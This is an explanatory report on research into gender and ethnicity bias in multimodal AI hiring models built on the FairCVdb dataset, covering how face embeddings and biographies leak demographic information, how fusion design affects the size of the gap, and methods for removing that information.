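With biased labels, the model predicted the test profiles' labels most accurately when its inputs included gender, less accurately when they included the face instead, and least accurately when they included neither. A developer who compared these three versions by accuracy alone would therefore choose the one that discriminates most.

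### Results for ethnicity

The researchers repeated the procedure with the ethnicity-biased labels. Their results identify the three groups only by number.

| Labels | Additional input | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Lowest rate divided by highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | Demographic attributes | 33% | 34% | 33% | 0.97 |
| Ethnicity-biased | Demographic attributes | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.01 |
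| Ethnicity-biased | None | 32% | 34% | 34% | 0.94 |
| Ethnicity-biased | Face embedding | 53% | 31% | 16% | 0.30 |

With the face embedding, Group 2's selection rate was 0.58 of Group 1's, and Group 3's was 0.30 of Group 1's. Both ratios are below four-fifths. Group 2 made up 31% of the shortlist, close to its one-third share of the applicants, but it still falls short because the four-fifths rule compares each group with the one that has the highest selection rate.

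### How the design affects the size of the gap

The researchers added the bias to the labels, so these numbers do not measure how much discrimination photographs cause in real hiring. The larger the penalty they chose, the wider the gaps would have been. *FairCVtest Demo* (Peña, Serna and colleagues, 2020), an interactive version, lets users choose the amount of bias and see how an applicant's score changes.

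The penalty also depends only on group membership, so two women with the same competencies receive the same penalty whatever they look like. Real assessors differ in their prejudices and may also react to an applicant's age, weight or attractiveness. A photograph could pass on those biases, but FairCVdb cannot show this.

A weak proxy can also have more effect in a balanced dataset than in a pool with few women. If women were 10% of applicants in the worked example instead of half, they would make up only 31% of those who list the hobby. A model that minimises absolute error would then deduct nothing from anyone, provided the labels contain little noise. A cue that matches gender 97% of the time would still do harm in this pool, because women would be 78% of the people who show it.

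The dataset is still used despite its artificial labels. *Gender and Ethnicity Bias Mitigation in Automatic Recruitment* (Petkova et al., 2025) used it to test a way of removing gender cues from biographies.

### Why withholding gender worked

The equal shortlist in the version without gender or a photograph seems to contradict the earlier finding that deleting the gender column achieves little.

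This happens because the researchers generated the competencies in the profiles independently of gender. Among applicants with any given combination of education, experience and languages, about half are women, and the model has no data that distinguishes them from the men. Since that share is about the same for every combination, the model can only lower everyone's score by a similar amount, as in the coin-toss case of the worked example, and the ranking stays almost unchanged.

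Peña and colleagues credit both the lack of gender information and the equal numbers of men and women, but it would be enough for gender to be independent of competencies. If women were 20% of applicants at every combination of competencies, the model would still have no basis for treating one combination differently from another because of gender.

Real application forms usually contain proxies for gender or race, such as career gaps, fields of study and languages. Even synthetic data can contain them. Peña and colleagues found that the competencies in the 2023 version of FairCVdb were a weak proxy for ethnicity. An employer who deletes the gender field and the photograph should therefore expect a smaller improvement than the one in the 2020 experiment.

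### Why face recognition preserves gender and ethnicity

A face-recognition network learns to give similar embeddings to photographs of the same person and different embeddings to photographs of different people. Features related to gender and ethnicity help because, unlike head angle, they usually stay the same across photographs of the same person, and they differ between many pairs of people.

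Dhar, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *How are attributes expressed in face DCNNs?*, estimated how much information two face-recognition networks held about a person's sex, age and sideways head angle during training. Information about all three declined as the networks learned to recognise people, but information about head angle declined fastest. The final embeddings contained the most information about age, then sex, then head angle. This is consistent with the networks retaining what helps to identify people, although Dhar and colleagues relied on another network's estimates of all three attributes.

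There is also a mathematical reason why an embedding that identifies people perfectly must retain some information about their gender and ethnicity, given in *TEMPER* (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues, 2026). Each person in the data has one recorded gender, so an embedding that determines who someone is also determines their gender. It therefore cannot be independent of gender, because knowing an independent embedding would leave gender as uncertain as before. The same reasoning applies to ethnicity.

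This argument alone does not explain how a hiring model can infer a stranger's gender. A randomly assigned staff number also identifies a person perfectly, but it reveals nothing about gender without the staff list, and a hiring model has no such list for new applicants. To infer their gender, it needs a pattern that women's embeddings share, so Öztürk and colleagues test their classifiers only on people absent from the training data.

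*An Attack on Facial Soft-biometric Privacy Enhancement* (2021) reports that face-recognition algorithms give higher similarity scores to different people of the same gender and race, and so confuse them more often. People of the same gender and race therefore tend to have similar face embeddings, so a hiring model that learns to penalize some of them can apply the same penalty to others.

### How accurately probes read the embeddings

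Gender and ethnic group are easy to extract from face embeddings. Morales and colleagues trained probes on ResNet-50 embeddings of 9,000 DiveFace photographs. On 1,800 photographs of other people, the probes identified gender with up to 97.7% accuracy and ethnic group with up to 98.8%. Both kinds of probe remained accurate when the researchers kept only a tenth of the numbers in each embedding.

Öztürk and colleagues made the test harder by training classifiers on one collection of photographs and testing them on others. They used embeddings from ArcFace, another face-recognition method. Their best classifiers identified gender with 96.0% accuracy and ethnicity, as one of four groups, with 90.0% accuracy averaged over the groups. With no attempt to remove gender information, a linear probe identified gender with only 65.1% accuracy, while a network with hidden layers reached 95.8%. An auditor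 who relied on the linear probe would have missed much of the leakage, which a hiring model with hidden layers might still use.

The leakage extends beyond gender and ethnicity. In *Beyond Identity*, Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020) tried to predict 113 attributes from two kinds of face embedding and succeeded with 74, including age. Labels biased against older applicants could therefore affect scores in the same way.

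Their results also suggest that networks keep more than stable traits. Hairstyles, beards, glasses and hats were easier to predict than the shape of the nose or mouth, even though a recognition system should ignore anything a person can change. Beards and lipstick are strongly related to gender in the photographs, so a classifier may partly infer them from gender. Gender would not explain the result for glasses, which could be predicted from one of the embeddings with 97.3% accuracy.

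Full-body images can also leak gender. *Dissecting Human Body Representations in Deep Networks Trained for Person Identification* (2025) found that linear models can extract gender from networks trained to recognise people by their bodies.

### Where the information sits

If one number in the embedding stood for gender, a developer could delete it. In *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification*, Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020) looked for such numbers in a network's 512-number embeddings of 22,357 photographs of 3,531 people. A linear probe given all 512 numbers identified gender with 91.1% accuracy.

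Almost three-quarters of the numbers in the embedding differed between men and women by more than chance would explain. But gender accounted for less than 0.5% of the variation in a typical number, compared with 69% for identity. Accuracy in predicting gender fell gradually as the researchers kept fewer randomly chosen numbers. Information about gender was therefore spread thinly across the embedding, and deleting a few numbers would not have removed it.

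*Face Attributes as Cues for Deep Face Recognition Understanding* (2021) reached a different conclusion. For each attribute tested, the best single unit in a face-recognition network predicted it less than 6 percentage points worse than a whole layer. The two studies may disagree because they examined different networks and layers. Parde and colleagues looked only at the final embedding, which is what a hiring model receives.

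Compressing the whole embedding can remove more. Öztürk and colleagues reduced their 512-number embeddings to 22 numbers with principal component analysis, a standard method that keeps the directions in which the data vary most. Accuracy in predicting gender fell to 58.4% and ethnicity to 35.1%, compared with 50% and 25% for guessing. The compression also made face recognition worse. When the system was set to wrongly match one in a thousand pairs of different people, it recognised 82.3% of pairs showing the same person, down from 97.6%.

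The 20 numbers in FairCVtest probably contained more information about gender than this, since a cue that matches gender only 58% of the time could hardly have produced a top 100 with 77 men. One possible reason is that Peña and colleagues compressed the embedding with a network layer designed to preserve face recognition. Another is that their training and test photographs came from the same collection, which makes patterns learned in training more likely to hold in the test. The length of an embedding is therefore a poor guide to how much it leaks, and a developer who compresses one still has to test the compressed version for leakage.

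## Photograph, biography and form data combined in one model

In the 2020 experiments, the hiring model received form data and at most a photograph. Many applicants also send text, and a model that receives all three can combine several hints about gender or ethnicity. Peña and colleagues extended FairCVtest in 2023 to study this case by adding a biography to every profile and training one network on all three inputs. They again compared fair labels with deliberately biased ones.

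### The extended profiles

The 2023 version of FairCVdb keeps the same photographs and number of profiles, but each profile also has a name, an occupation and a short biography from De-Arteaga and colleagues' collection. The number of competencies fell from twelve to seven because the form covers three languages instead of eight.

The biographies come from ten occupations in four sectors: journalism and audiovisual work, law and accounting, healthcare, and education. Each sector has 6,000 biographies, balanced by gender. Peña and colleagues left out the first sentence of each biography, as De-Arteaga and colleagues had done, but the standard version keeps pronouns and titles such as "she" and "Ms".

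The merit formula has one new term, suitability, which takes one of four values from 0.25 to 1 depending on how well the applicant's sector fits the advertised job. This gives the model a legitimate reason to use the biography, where words about courtrooms or hospital wards reveal the sector, but still no legitimate reason to use the photograph.

The researchers matched biographies to profiles by gender but not by ethnicity. A profile with a woman's photograph therefore has a woman's biography, but the two women may differ in ethnicity. As a result, the text in this dataset can leak a profile's gender but not its ethnicity, whereas a real applicant's text can leak both.

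### Three branches and one score

The network has a separate branch for each type of input. The photograph branch uses the face-recognition network from the 2020 experiments to reduce the image to 20 numbers. The biography branch uses fastText, a ready-made set of word embeddings, to turn each word into 300 numbers. A recurrent layer then reads the words in both directions and condenses them into one embedding. The third branch supplies the seven competencies.

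The network then joins the outputs of the three branches and passes them through two layers, of 40 and 20 units, to a final unit that gives a score between 0 and 1. Fusion is the step at which a model combines its modalities. FairCVtest uses early fusion, which joins the features before the model calculates any score. In late fusion, a separate model scores each modality and a last step combines the scores, for instance by averaging them. Usage of these terms varies. *Equitable Electronic Health Record Prediction with FAME* (Hooman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses "early fusion" only for joining data at the input and calls joining embeddings "joint fusion".

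### Results with fair and biased labels

Peña and colleagues call training on fair labels the Neutral scenario and training on biased labels the Biased scenario. The inputs are the same in both, so any difference between their results comes from the labels. A third scenario, Agnostic, uses biased labels but removes many cues to gender and ethnicity from the profiles. The researchers shortlisted the 1,000 highest-scoring of the 4,800 applicants in the test set.

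| Measure | Neutral | Biased |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, men and women | 0.019 | 0.320 |
| Men in the top 1,000 | 51.9% | 72.9% |
| Women in the top 1,000 | 48.1% | 27.1% |
| Selection-rate ratio, gender | 0.93 | 0.37 |
| KL divergence, average of ethnic group pairs | 0.023 | 0.178 |
| Group 1 in the top 1,000 | 34.2% | 50.8% |
| Group 2 in the top 1,000 | 35.0% | 30.4% |
| Group 3 in the top 1,000 | 30.8% | 18.8% |
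| Lowest ethnic group's rate divided by highest | 0.88 | 0.37 |

Chance could explain the small differences in the Neutral scenario. If gender made no difference to the scores, about 19 in 20 such shortlists would contain between 472 and 528 men, and the Neutral shortlist contained 519. The Biased shortlist contained 729 men, so the model shortlisted 30% of the men and 11% of the women.

The gender ratio of 0.37 is not directly comparable with the 0.30 that the photograph produced in 2020, because the earlier shortlist took the top 2% of applicants and this one took the top 21%. KL divergence does not depend on the size of the shortlist. If scores are roughly normal, a KL divergence of 0.320 corresponds to a gap of 0.80 standard deviations between men and women, up from 0.58 with the photograph in 2020. A gap of 0.80 would put about 88 men in a top 100, compared with 77 under the earlier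 model. The biography probably helped the model apply the penalty more fully, although the two versions also differ in their competencies and perhaps in the size of the penalty.

Only one of the three groups kept its fair scores in the ethnicity-biased labels, and the order of the results suggests it was Group 2. Even with accurate labels, Group 2 was selected at only 0.60 times the rate of Group 1, well below the four-fifths benchmark, because its members were competing for places with applicants whose scores the model had learned to inflate.

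Real labels may vary with gender too. In *AVI-Personality (2026)*, a dataset of recorded video interviews, gender and education were the most consistent demographic predictors of observers' competency ratings. This does not prove that the observers were unfair, but a model trained on their ratings would learn the pattern either way.

### What the fused layer contains

The shortlists show that the model used gender and ethnicity, but not how it represented them. To find out, Peña and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier as probes on the output of the first layer after fusion, 40 numbers per applicant. A support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that best separates groups, was the most accurate in both scenarios. The other two came within four percentage points of it.

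| Attribute | Guessing | Neutral | Biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50% | 65.0% | 89.5% |
| Ethnicity | 33% | 54.1% | 76.4% |

Guessing is right more often with two genders than with three ethnic groups, so the probes are easier to compare if each one's accuracy is expressed as a share of the distance from chance to 100%. That share rises from 30% to 79% for gender and from 31% to 65% for ethnicity. The smaller rise for ethnicity fits the design of the data, in which gender leaks through both the photograph and the biography, while ethnicity leaks through the photograph and, weakly, the competencies.

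Photographs and pronouns were equally available in both scenarios, so the rise must come from training, which adjusts the network's weights to reduce its error. With fair labels, separating women from men does not reduce the error, so training does not strengthen that distinction, and the 65% reflects what remains of the gender information in the inputs. With biased labels, the same distinction reduces the error on women's profiles. Training then concentrates gender information that was scattered across the inputs by strengthening the connections from pronouns and facial features to the units that separate the two groups.

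This comparison is stronger evidence than a single probe, which may detect information that the network never uses. Here the additional information appeared only when it helped predict the labels, and the score gap appeared with it.

The final scores reveal much less about an individual applicant's gender than the fused layer does. With a gap of 0.80 standard deviations, someone who saw only the scores and guessed "woman" for every below-average one would be right about 66% of the time, compared with 89.5% for the probe. A low score may result from low merit or from the penalty, and the score alone does not show which. An auditor with access to the fused layer can therefore find a large amount of gender information that would be hard to infer from individual scores.

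The ethnicity figure for the Neutral scenario may be unreliable, because two of its three probe results, 54.13% and 51.94%, are identical to those Peña and colleagues give for gender in the Agnostic scenario. Both results are unlikely to match to two decimal places by chance, so one pair may be a copying error. The gender results do not depend on the ethnicity figure.

### How weak cues add up

A single pronoun in these biographies usually reveals the person's gender. In other profiles, such as anonymised résumés without photographs, each remaining cue may be unreliable on its own, but a model can still identify gender by combining them.

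Suppose three independent cues, such as a hobby, a field of study and a writing style, each match gender 75% of the time, and a majority vote guesses gender from them, as in the earlier example with three proxies. All three cues are right 42.2% of the time (0.75³), and exactly two are right another 42.2% of the time (3 × 0.75² × 0.25), so the vote is right 84.4% of the time. With five such cues it is right 89.6% of the time, and with seven, 92.9%.

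The gain from combining the three cues is uneven. All three agree in 44% of profiles, and they are right in 96.4% of those. In the other 56%, the majority is right only 75% of the time, no more often than one cue alone.

The penalty follows the same pattern. In the earlier worked example, assessors marked every woman down by 0.20 and the model minimises squared error. The model now deducts 0.193 from an applicant with three cues typical of women, 0.15 from one with two, 0.05 from one with one, and 0.007 from one with none. The average gap between women and men is 0.104, about twice the 0.05 that a single cue would produce. Women with all three cues receive almost the full penalty, as do the 1.6% of men who have all three.

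Real cues are rarely independent. A career gap and a period of part-time work may both result from caring for children, so the second adds little information once the first is known. If two of the three cues always agreed, the majority vote would always match those two, and accuracy would stay at 75%.

In one study with real data, adding a second data source made gender and age only slightly easier to predict. Khan, Nilackshan and colleagues (2026), in *Identity by Design, Demographics by Accident*, probed two networks that recognise people by how they use a touchscreen, first with touch data alone and then with motion-sensor readings added. The motion readings made both networks better at recognising people. They also raised probe accuracy for gender from 62.0% to 63.5% in one network and from 62.7% to 65.5% in the other, with similar rises for age. The motion readings may contain little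 information about gender, or may largely repeat what is in the touch data. The dataset covers 486 people, so gains this small could also be partly due to chance.

When one type of input is very revealing, the others can become almost irrelevant. In *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked six vision-language models, which are general-purpose models that accept both images and text, to infer personal details from more than 500 synthetic social media profiles. Two language models graded the answers from 0 to 100. The average score for sex was 18.5 with text alone and 92.9 with text and images, and the score for age rose from 7.2 to 44.0. The text-only score for sex probably understates the leakage, because always guessing the same sex would score about 50. The models may often have given no answer. With images added, the score for hobbies, which people tend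 to mention in writing, fell from 70.2 to 61.6.

### Early and late fusion compared

FairCVtest uses only early fusion. *Exploring Fusion Techniques in Multimodal AI-Based Recruitment* (Swati, Roy and Ntoutsi, 2024) uses the same dataset to compare early fusion with late fusion and with single-modality models. It measures bias by KL divergence and accuracy by mean absolute error. For ethnicity, the divergence is averaged over the three pairs of groups.

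| Input | Gender KL, fair labels | Error, fair labels | Gender KL, gender-biased labels | Error, gender-biased labels | Ethnicity KL, ethnicity-biased labels | Error, ethnicity-biased labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The labels themselves | 0.005 | – | 0.262 | – | 0.526 | – |
| Form data only | 0.015 | 0.060 | 0.011 | 0.073 | 0.048 | 0.082 |
| Biography only | 0.008 | 0.092 | 0.829 | 0.079 | 0.017 | 0.115 |
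| Photograph only | 0.012 | 0.100 | 1.842 | 0.104 | 0.973 | 0.111 |
| Early fusion | 0.017 | 0.026 | 0.261 | 0.032 | 0.174 | 0.059 |
| Late fusion | 0.004 | 0.084 | 0.481 | 0.090 | 0.206 | 0.103 |

The results for models given only one type of data largely follow from how Peña and colleagues built the profiles. As in 2020, the model given only form data shows almost no gender gap, even with biased labels. The model given only biographies shows a large gender gap and almost no ethnicity gap. The biographies were matched to profiles by gender alone, which is a simpler explanation than Swati and colleagues' suggestion that job-related words may be more skewed by gender than by ethnicity.

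The photograph-only value of 1.842 is seven times the divergence of the labels, but the model is unlikely to have learned a larger penalty than the labels contain. With fair labels, nearly all its scores lay between 0.39 and 0.44, because a photograph contains no information about merit here and the best prediction is close to the same middle value for everyone. If the spread stayed that narrow with biased labels (a standard deviation of about 0.0125), a difference of only 0.024 between men's and women's average scores would produce a value of 1.842. The real spread may well have been wider, but the value still does not mean that the penalty was seven times as large.

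### Is early fusion fairer?

Swati and colleagues conclude that early fusion generally gives fairer results with less error, and AI4Europe's catalogue entry for their work, *Exploring Bias and Fusion in Multimodal AI Recruitment with FairCVdb*, also recommends it for accurate and fair applications. Early fusion had a lower divergence than late fusion with both kinds of biased label. But its gender divergence, 0.261, was almost equal to the 0.262 in the labels, so the model reproduced the bias that the researchers had injected. A fair model would have had a divergence close to the fair labels' 0.005, and no model that received a photograph or a biography had one that low.

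Early fusion's error is measured against biased labels, so a low error does not count in its favour either. As a rough estimate, if the photograph-only model gives almost everyone the same score and is wrong by 0.100 on average, the labels have a standard deviation of about 0.125. A divergence of 0.262 then puts women's labels about 0.09 below men's. A model that gave equally good women and men the same score would miss these labels by at least 0.045 on average. Early fusion could not have reached its total error of 0.032 without reproducing most of the penalty against women.

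*Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment (2026)* avoids this problem when it uses FairCVdb. It trains models on the gender-biased labels, as an employer with biased records would, and uses the fair labels only to judge how fairly the models rank applicants.

For ethnicity, early fusion's divergence was 0.174, about a third of the 0.526 in the labels and close to the 0.178 that Peña and colleagues found with a similar network. The model received fewer cues to ethnicity than to gender, so it could reproduce less of the penalty, and its error rose to 0.059. The reduction is therefore not evidence that early fusion corrects bias.

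Late fusion does seem worse for an employer who ranks applicants. If scores are again roughly normal, the gender gap is 0.72 standard deviations with early fusion and 0.98 with late fusion. In a shortlist of the top fifth, women would make up about 26% with early fusion and 19% with late fusion, compared with 50% if the scores reflected merit alone.

Swati and colleagues suggest that late fusion adds up the biases of separately trained models. Averaging the models' scores could have this effect. Suppose that the form-data score reflects merit, with a standard deviation of 0.12 and no gender gap, while the photograph and biography scores each contain only a penalty of 0.09 for women. Averaging the three reduces the standard deviation of merit to 0.04, but the penalty only to 0.06. Relative to differences in merit, the penalty therefore grows from 0.75 to 1.5 standard deviations, which lowers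 women further in a ranking. The effect in the experiment was weaker, presumably because the biography also contained some information about merit.

With fair labels, late fusion had the lower divergence for gender, 0.004 against 0.017, although both values are tiny. Swati and colleagues report one value for each model and do not show how much it varies between training runs. For the gender-biased labels, Peña and colleagues' early-fusion network had a divergence of 0.320 rather than 0.261, so small differences between these figures mean little.

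Late fusion also produces a separate score for each modality, a practical advantage that a single divergence does not measure. An auditor can see which modality contains the gap, and a developer can drop its score without retraining the others. In this dataset, dropping the photograph and the biography would remove nearly all the gender gap but also make the scores less accurate. With fair labels, the error was 0.060 for form data alone and 0.026 for early fusion. The improvement probably came from the biography, since the photograph has no bearing on merit.

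### Fusion outside hiring

Evidence from other fields does not favour one kind of fusion, or even show that adding modalities consistently makes a model more or less fair. Much of this evidence comes from hospitals, where patients' records combine notes, measurements and images.

Sampath, Pratheesh and colleagues (2025), in *The Multimodal Paradox*, added modalities one at a time to models that predict hospital and intensive-care admissions. Accuracy rose on both of their datasets. On one, the gap between white and non-white patients in predicted admissions widened. On the other, the researchers report that fairness improved, but they base this on increases in selection rates and recall, which can occur without the gap between groups narrowing. When they withheld some modalities from the trained models, accuracy and fairness declined. A hiring model trained on complete profiles could likewise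 be less accurate and less fair when applicants choose not to send a photograph.

Hooman and colleagues compared models for three predictions about 33,721 intensive-care patients. They based their measure of unfairness on how far each group's error rate was from the overall rate, averaged over ethnicity, age and type of insurance.

| Prediction | Clinical notes only | Equal-weight fusion | FAME |
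|---|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | 0.82% | 1.39% | 0.44% |
| Stay of seven days or more | 0.66% | 0.34% | 0.02% |
| Mechanical ventilation | 1.98% | 3.11% | 2.77% |

Combining notes, measurements and demographic data with equal weights was less fair than using the notes alone in two of the three tasks. Hooman and colleagues' method, FAME, measures the unfairness of each type of data during training and gives more weight to the fairer types. It also adjusts individual features and adds a penalty for unfairness to the training objective. The full method was fairer than equal weighting in every task, but for ventilation it was still less fair than the notes alone. Used alone, without the feature adjustment, the weighting was less fair than equal weights in two tasks. The results for length of stay are doubtful because FAME predicted it almost perfectly from the first 24 hours of data,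 which suggests that the inputs may have contained the answer.

*FAIR_XAI (2026)*, an audit of vision-language models that assess people's wellbeing, shows that biases do not always accumulate when modalities are combined. Bias depended heavily on how the modalities were fused, and adding other modalities diluted the bias that came from text. Dilution is plausible when the added modality contains useful information and few demographic cues, because the model then relies less on the biased one. A job applicant's photograph is the opposite case, because it contains many demographic cues and no information about merit.

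Training a fused model to be fair can also fail on new people. In *Fairness-Aware Multimodal Transformer Modeling for Real-Time Student Attention Estimation (2026)*, a penalty on the difference in error between genders seemed to work during validation. But on people the researchers had kept out of training, the penalised model was less accurate and had larger demographic gaps than the model trained without the penalty.

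### Finding the modality that leaks

Peña and colleagues probed their network only after it had combined its inputs, so the 89.5% accuracy for gender does not show how much of the gender information came from the photograph and how much from the biography. Probes placed before that point can measure the two separately.

Subasi and Chudziak (2026), in *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, separately probed the text and video branches of a system that flags harmful TikTok clips. Each probe tried to identify whether a clip was in Vietnamese, in English or in no clearly detected language. The text probe had an F1 score of 0.71, compared with 0.30 after the researchers shuffled the group labels at random. The video probe scored 0.34, compared with 0.33 after shuffling, so it detected no trace of language. Shuffling gives each branch its own baseline, which is safer than assuming that guessing would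 do equally well on both.

They also tried removing one modality at a time. Without video, the system flagged every clip, so the difference in wrongly flagged clips disappeared. An employer who removed a modality from a hiring model could likewise mistake equal scores for fair ones when the model had stopped distinguishing between applicants. Checking accuracy alongside the gap would help catch this.

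Differences between groups were hardest to detect in the final decisions. The largest gap in the rate of wrongly flagged clips was 8 percentage points, but it was based on 58 harmless clips, only 12 of them in the smaller group, and was not statistically significant. The probes could use all 790 test clips. Hiring audits have the same problem when few applicants belong to a group or few qualified ones can be identified. In such cases, a probe may detect leakage long before there are enough decisions to test for discrimination.

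## Removing gender and ethnicity information from the profile

If an audit finds that a biography or photograph leaks gender, the developer can drop it, but dropping a biography also discards information about the applicant's work. Researchers in Madrid and Brussels have tried to keep each kind of data and remove only what it reveals about gender or ethnicity. Both groups trained on FairCVdb profiles and their biased labels, so their results are roughly comparable.

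### SensitiveNets

SensitiveNets, the method Morales and colleagues presented with the DiveFace photographs, is designed to remove gender and ethnicity information from face embeddings. It leaves the face-recognition network unchanged and trains extra layers that turn each embedding into a new one. The new embeddings should still make it possible to tell people apart.

To preserve recognition, the training uses sets of three photographs, two of the same person and one of someone else. Its error falls as the two matching embeddings move closer together and the third moves away. To remove gender, it uses a detector, a classifier already trained to read gender from embeddings, and adds a penalty for each photograph:

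Λ = log(1 + |0.9 − P|)

P is the probability that the detector gives to one fixed answer, such as "male", for every photograph. The penalty is zero at P = 0.9. With natural logarithms, it is 0.63 for a woman's photograph with P = 0.02 and 0.08 for a man's with P = 0.98. Training therefore pushes all the embeddings towards the same answer. If the detector answers "male" for everyone, its answers give no information about a person's gender.

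A detector may miss some cues, so the method works in rounds. After training one layer, it retrains the detector on that layer's output, where the detector may find gender cues it had not used before. The next layer trains against the retrained detector. Morales and colleagues needed at least three layers. To remove ethnicity as well, they alternated the fixed answer between "male" and one of the ethnic groups.

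In tests with new probes of three kinds, the best probe's accuracy fell from 97.7% to 58.8% for gender and from 98.8% to 55.1% for ethnicity, compared with 50% and 33% for guessing. Accuracy in deciding whether two photographs show the same person fell only from 98.4% to 95.8%. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs not used in training, probes still identified gender with up to 67.3% accuracy. An earlier method that disguises gender in the photograph itself barely affected the embeddings, and probes remained at least 98.3% accurate.

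### Hiring scores after SensitiveNets

In 2020, Peña and colleagues replaced the ordinary face embedding in their hiring model with one from which SensitiveNets had removed gender and ethnicity information. The gap between men's and women's shares of the top 100 fell from 54 percentage points to 0, and the gap between the most and least selected ethnic groups fell from 37 points to 5. With 100 places and three equal groups, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 10 points, so the remaining 5 points are not evidence of bias.

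In the Agnostic scenario of 2023, Peña and colleagues used a cleaned face embedding and a scrubbed biography. They again shortlisted the top 1,000 applicants and probed the layer where the network combines its different types of input.

| Measure | Biased | Agnostic |
|---|---|---|
| Men in the top 1,000 | 72.9% | 52.8% |
| Selection-rate ratio, gender | 0.37 | 0.89 |
| Group 1 in the top 1,000 | 50.8% | 36.7% |
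| Group 2 in the top 1,000 | 30.4% | 32.7% |
| Group 3 in the top 1,000 | 18.8% | 30.6% |
| Lowest ethnic group's rate divided by highest | 0.37 | 0.83 |
| KL divergence, average of ethnic group pairs | 0.178 | 0.061 |
| Probe accuracy, gender | 89.5% | 54.1% |
| Probe accuracy, ethnicity | 76.4% | 48.9% |

Both ratios now pass the four-fifths benchmark. The number of men on the shortlist, 528, is at the upper end of what chance would produce. Group 3's share is almost the same as the 30.8% it had with fair labels, so the biased labels no longer seem to lower it at this cut-off.

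The ethnic groups' scores, however, diverge more than the shortlist suggests. If the scores had the same bell-shaped distribution in every group and differed only in their averages, a divergence of 0.061 would mean that the lowest group was selected about half as often as the highest. It was actually selected 0.83 times as often. The scores probably differ more below the cut-off, so a longer shortlist might show a wider gap.

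### The ethnicity signal that remained

The probe's 48.9% accuracy for ethnicity is well above the 33% expected from guessing. Peña and colleagues attribute the remaining signal to the competencies, which they had not cleaned and describe as a weak proxy for ethnicity.

In the 2024 fusion experiments, Swati and colleagues trained one model on form data alone. Its ethnicity divergence was 0.014 with fair labels and 0.048 with ethnicity-biased ones, as expected if the competencies reveal a little about ethnicity. The biography-only model's divergence barely changed, from 0.014 to 0.017. These results are only modest support, because there is one value per model and even the photograph-only model had a divergence of 0.032 with fair labels.

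The 2020 data do not support this explanation. A model given only competencies and ethnicity-biased labels selected candidates from the three ethnic groups almost equally, so the competencies in that version were not a noticeable proxy for ethnicity. The 2023 competencies could differ, but Peña and colleagues do not explain how they became related to ethnicity.

The ethnicity signal may also come from the cleaned photographs. Probes of Morales and colleagues' cleaned embeddings identified ethnicity with 53.5% to 55.1% accuracy, compared with 48% to 50% for the three probes in the Agnostic scenario. The face alone could therefore account for the whole signal, although FairCVtest uses a shorter embedding, which may leak less. Peña and colleagues probed only the combined layer. Probing the competencies and the cleaned face separately would show where the signal comes from.

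### Masking words that influence the score

Removing gender information from a biography requires finding the words that reveal it. *PBa-LLM* (Mancera, Morales and colleagues, 2025) uses named-entity recognition, which finds names of people, places and organisations but not ordinary words such as "husband".

In their 2025 study, Peña and colleagues used a biased hiring model to find such words. The model received competencies and a biography but no photograph. One version used the language model BERT to convert the biography into embeddings, and another used RoBERTa. After training the model on the gender-biased labels, they used a method called integrated gradients to measure how much each word contributed to the score.

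The method starts from a blank profile, with filler for words and zeros for competencies, and changes it in small steps into the real one. At each step it calculates the gradient, which shows how much the score would change if a word's embedding changed slightly. A word's contribution is its average gradient multiplied by the total change in its embedding. The contributions of all the inputs add up to the difference between the blank profile's score and the real one's. For example, if the blank profile scores 0.40 and the real one 0.50, "surgery" might contribute +0.16 and "husband" −0.06.

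Peña and colleagues took the 20 most influential words from each profile. They listed the 30 most frequent of these for women and for men in each of the four job sectors, leaving out words with little meaning. Some words on the lists described the sector, while others appeared for only one gender, such as "children" for women in education and "husband" on one of the women's lists. In the education sector, the women's lists also included "psychology" and "health", and the men's included "technology", "engineering" and "economics". The researchers replaced the gendered words and all names with a neutral placeholder and retrained the model on the same biased labels.

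### Training against an adversary

Their second method leaves the text unchanged and removes gender information inside the network. While the hiring model trains, a second classifier, the adversary, learns to predict gender from one of the model's hidden layers. The hiring model's training minimises its usual error plus λ times the mutual information between gender and that layer, which measures how much the layer's 300 numbers reduce uncertainty about gender. The value of λ, here 0.1, sets the weight given to removing gender information.

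Calculating the mutual information exactly would require the true probability of each gender for every possible set of 300 numbers, so training uses the adversary's predictions as an estimate. Training adjusts the hiring model to make these predictions less certain and the adversary to make them more accurate.

The table compares both methods with ordinary training on fair and biased labels. Recall is the share of the 500 applicants with the highest fair scores who were also in the model's top 500.

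| Model and training | Men in the top 500 | Women in the top 500 | Selection-rate ratio | Recall, men | Recall, women | Recall, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fair labels | 48.6% | 51.4% | 0.946 | 76.8% | 79.6% | 78.2% |
| BERT, biased labels | 69.4% | 30.6% | 0.441 | 87.6% | 54.8% | 71.2% |
| BERT, biased labels, masking | 50.8% | 49.2% | 0.969 | 74.4% | 76.4% | 75.4% |
| BERT, biased labels, adversary | 54.2% | 45.8% | 0.845 | 86.4% | 79.6% | 83.0% |
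| RoBERTa, fair labels | 47.8% | 52.2% | 0.916 | 74.0% | 77.2% | 75.2% |
| RoBERTa, biased labels | 67.0% | 33.0% | 0.493 | 83.6% | 56.0% | 69.8% |
| RoBERTa, biased labels, masking | 49.0% | 51.0% | 0.961 | 71.6% | 74.4% | 73.0% |
| RoBERTa, biased labels, adversary | 54.6% | 45.4% | 0.831 | 83.4% | 76.6% | 80.0% |

Masking produced more balanced shortlists than the adversary, but lower recall. The KL divergence between men's and women's scores was above 0.3 for both biased models. Masking reduced it to 0.027 with BERT and 0.017 with RoBERTa, while the adversary reduced it to 0.042 and 0.049, respectively.

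### Why removal can help find qualified women

Removing this information made the model better at finding good applicants, because the biased model had used gender to give some of the places to less qualified men.

The 500 applicants with the highest fair scores are 250 men and 250 women. The biased BERT model shortlisted 347 men and 153 women, of whom 219 men and 137 women were in this top 500. The other 128 men and 16 women had lower fair scores. A woman therefore needed more merit than a man to reach the shortlist, and 113 of the 250 qualified women missed out.

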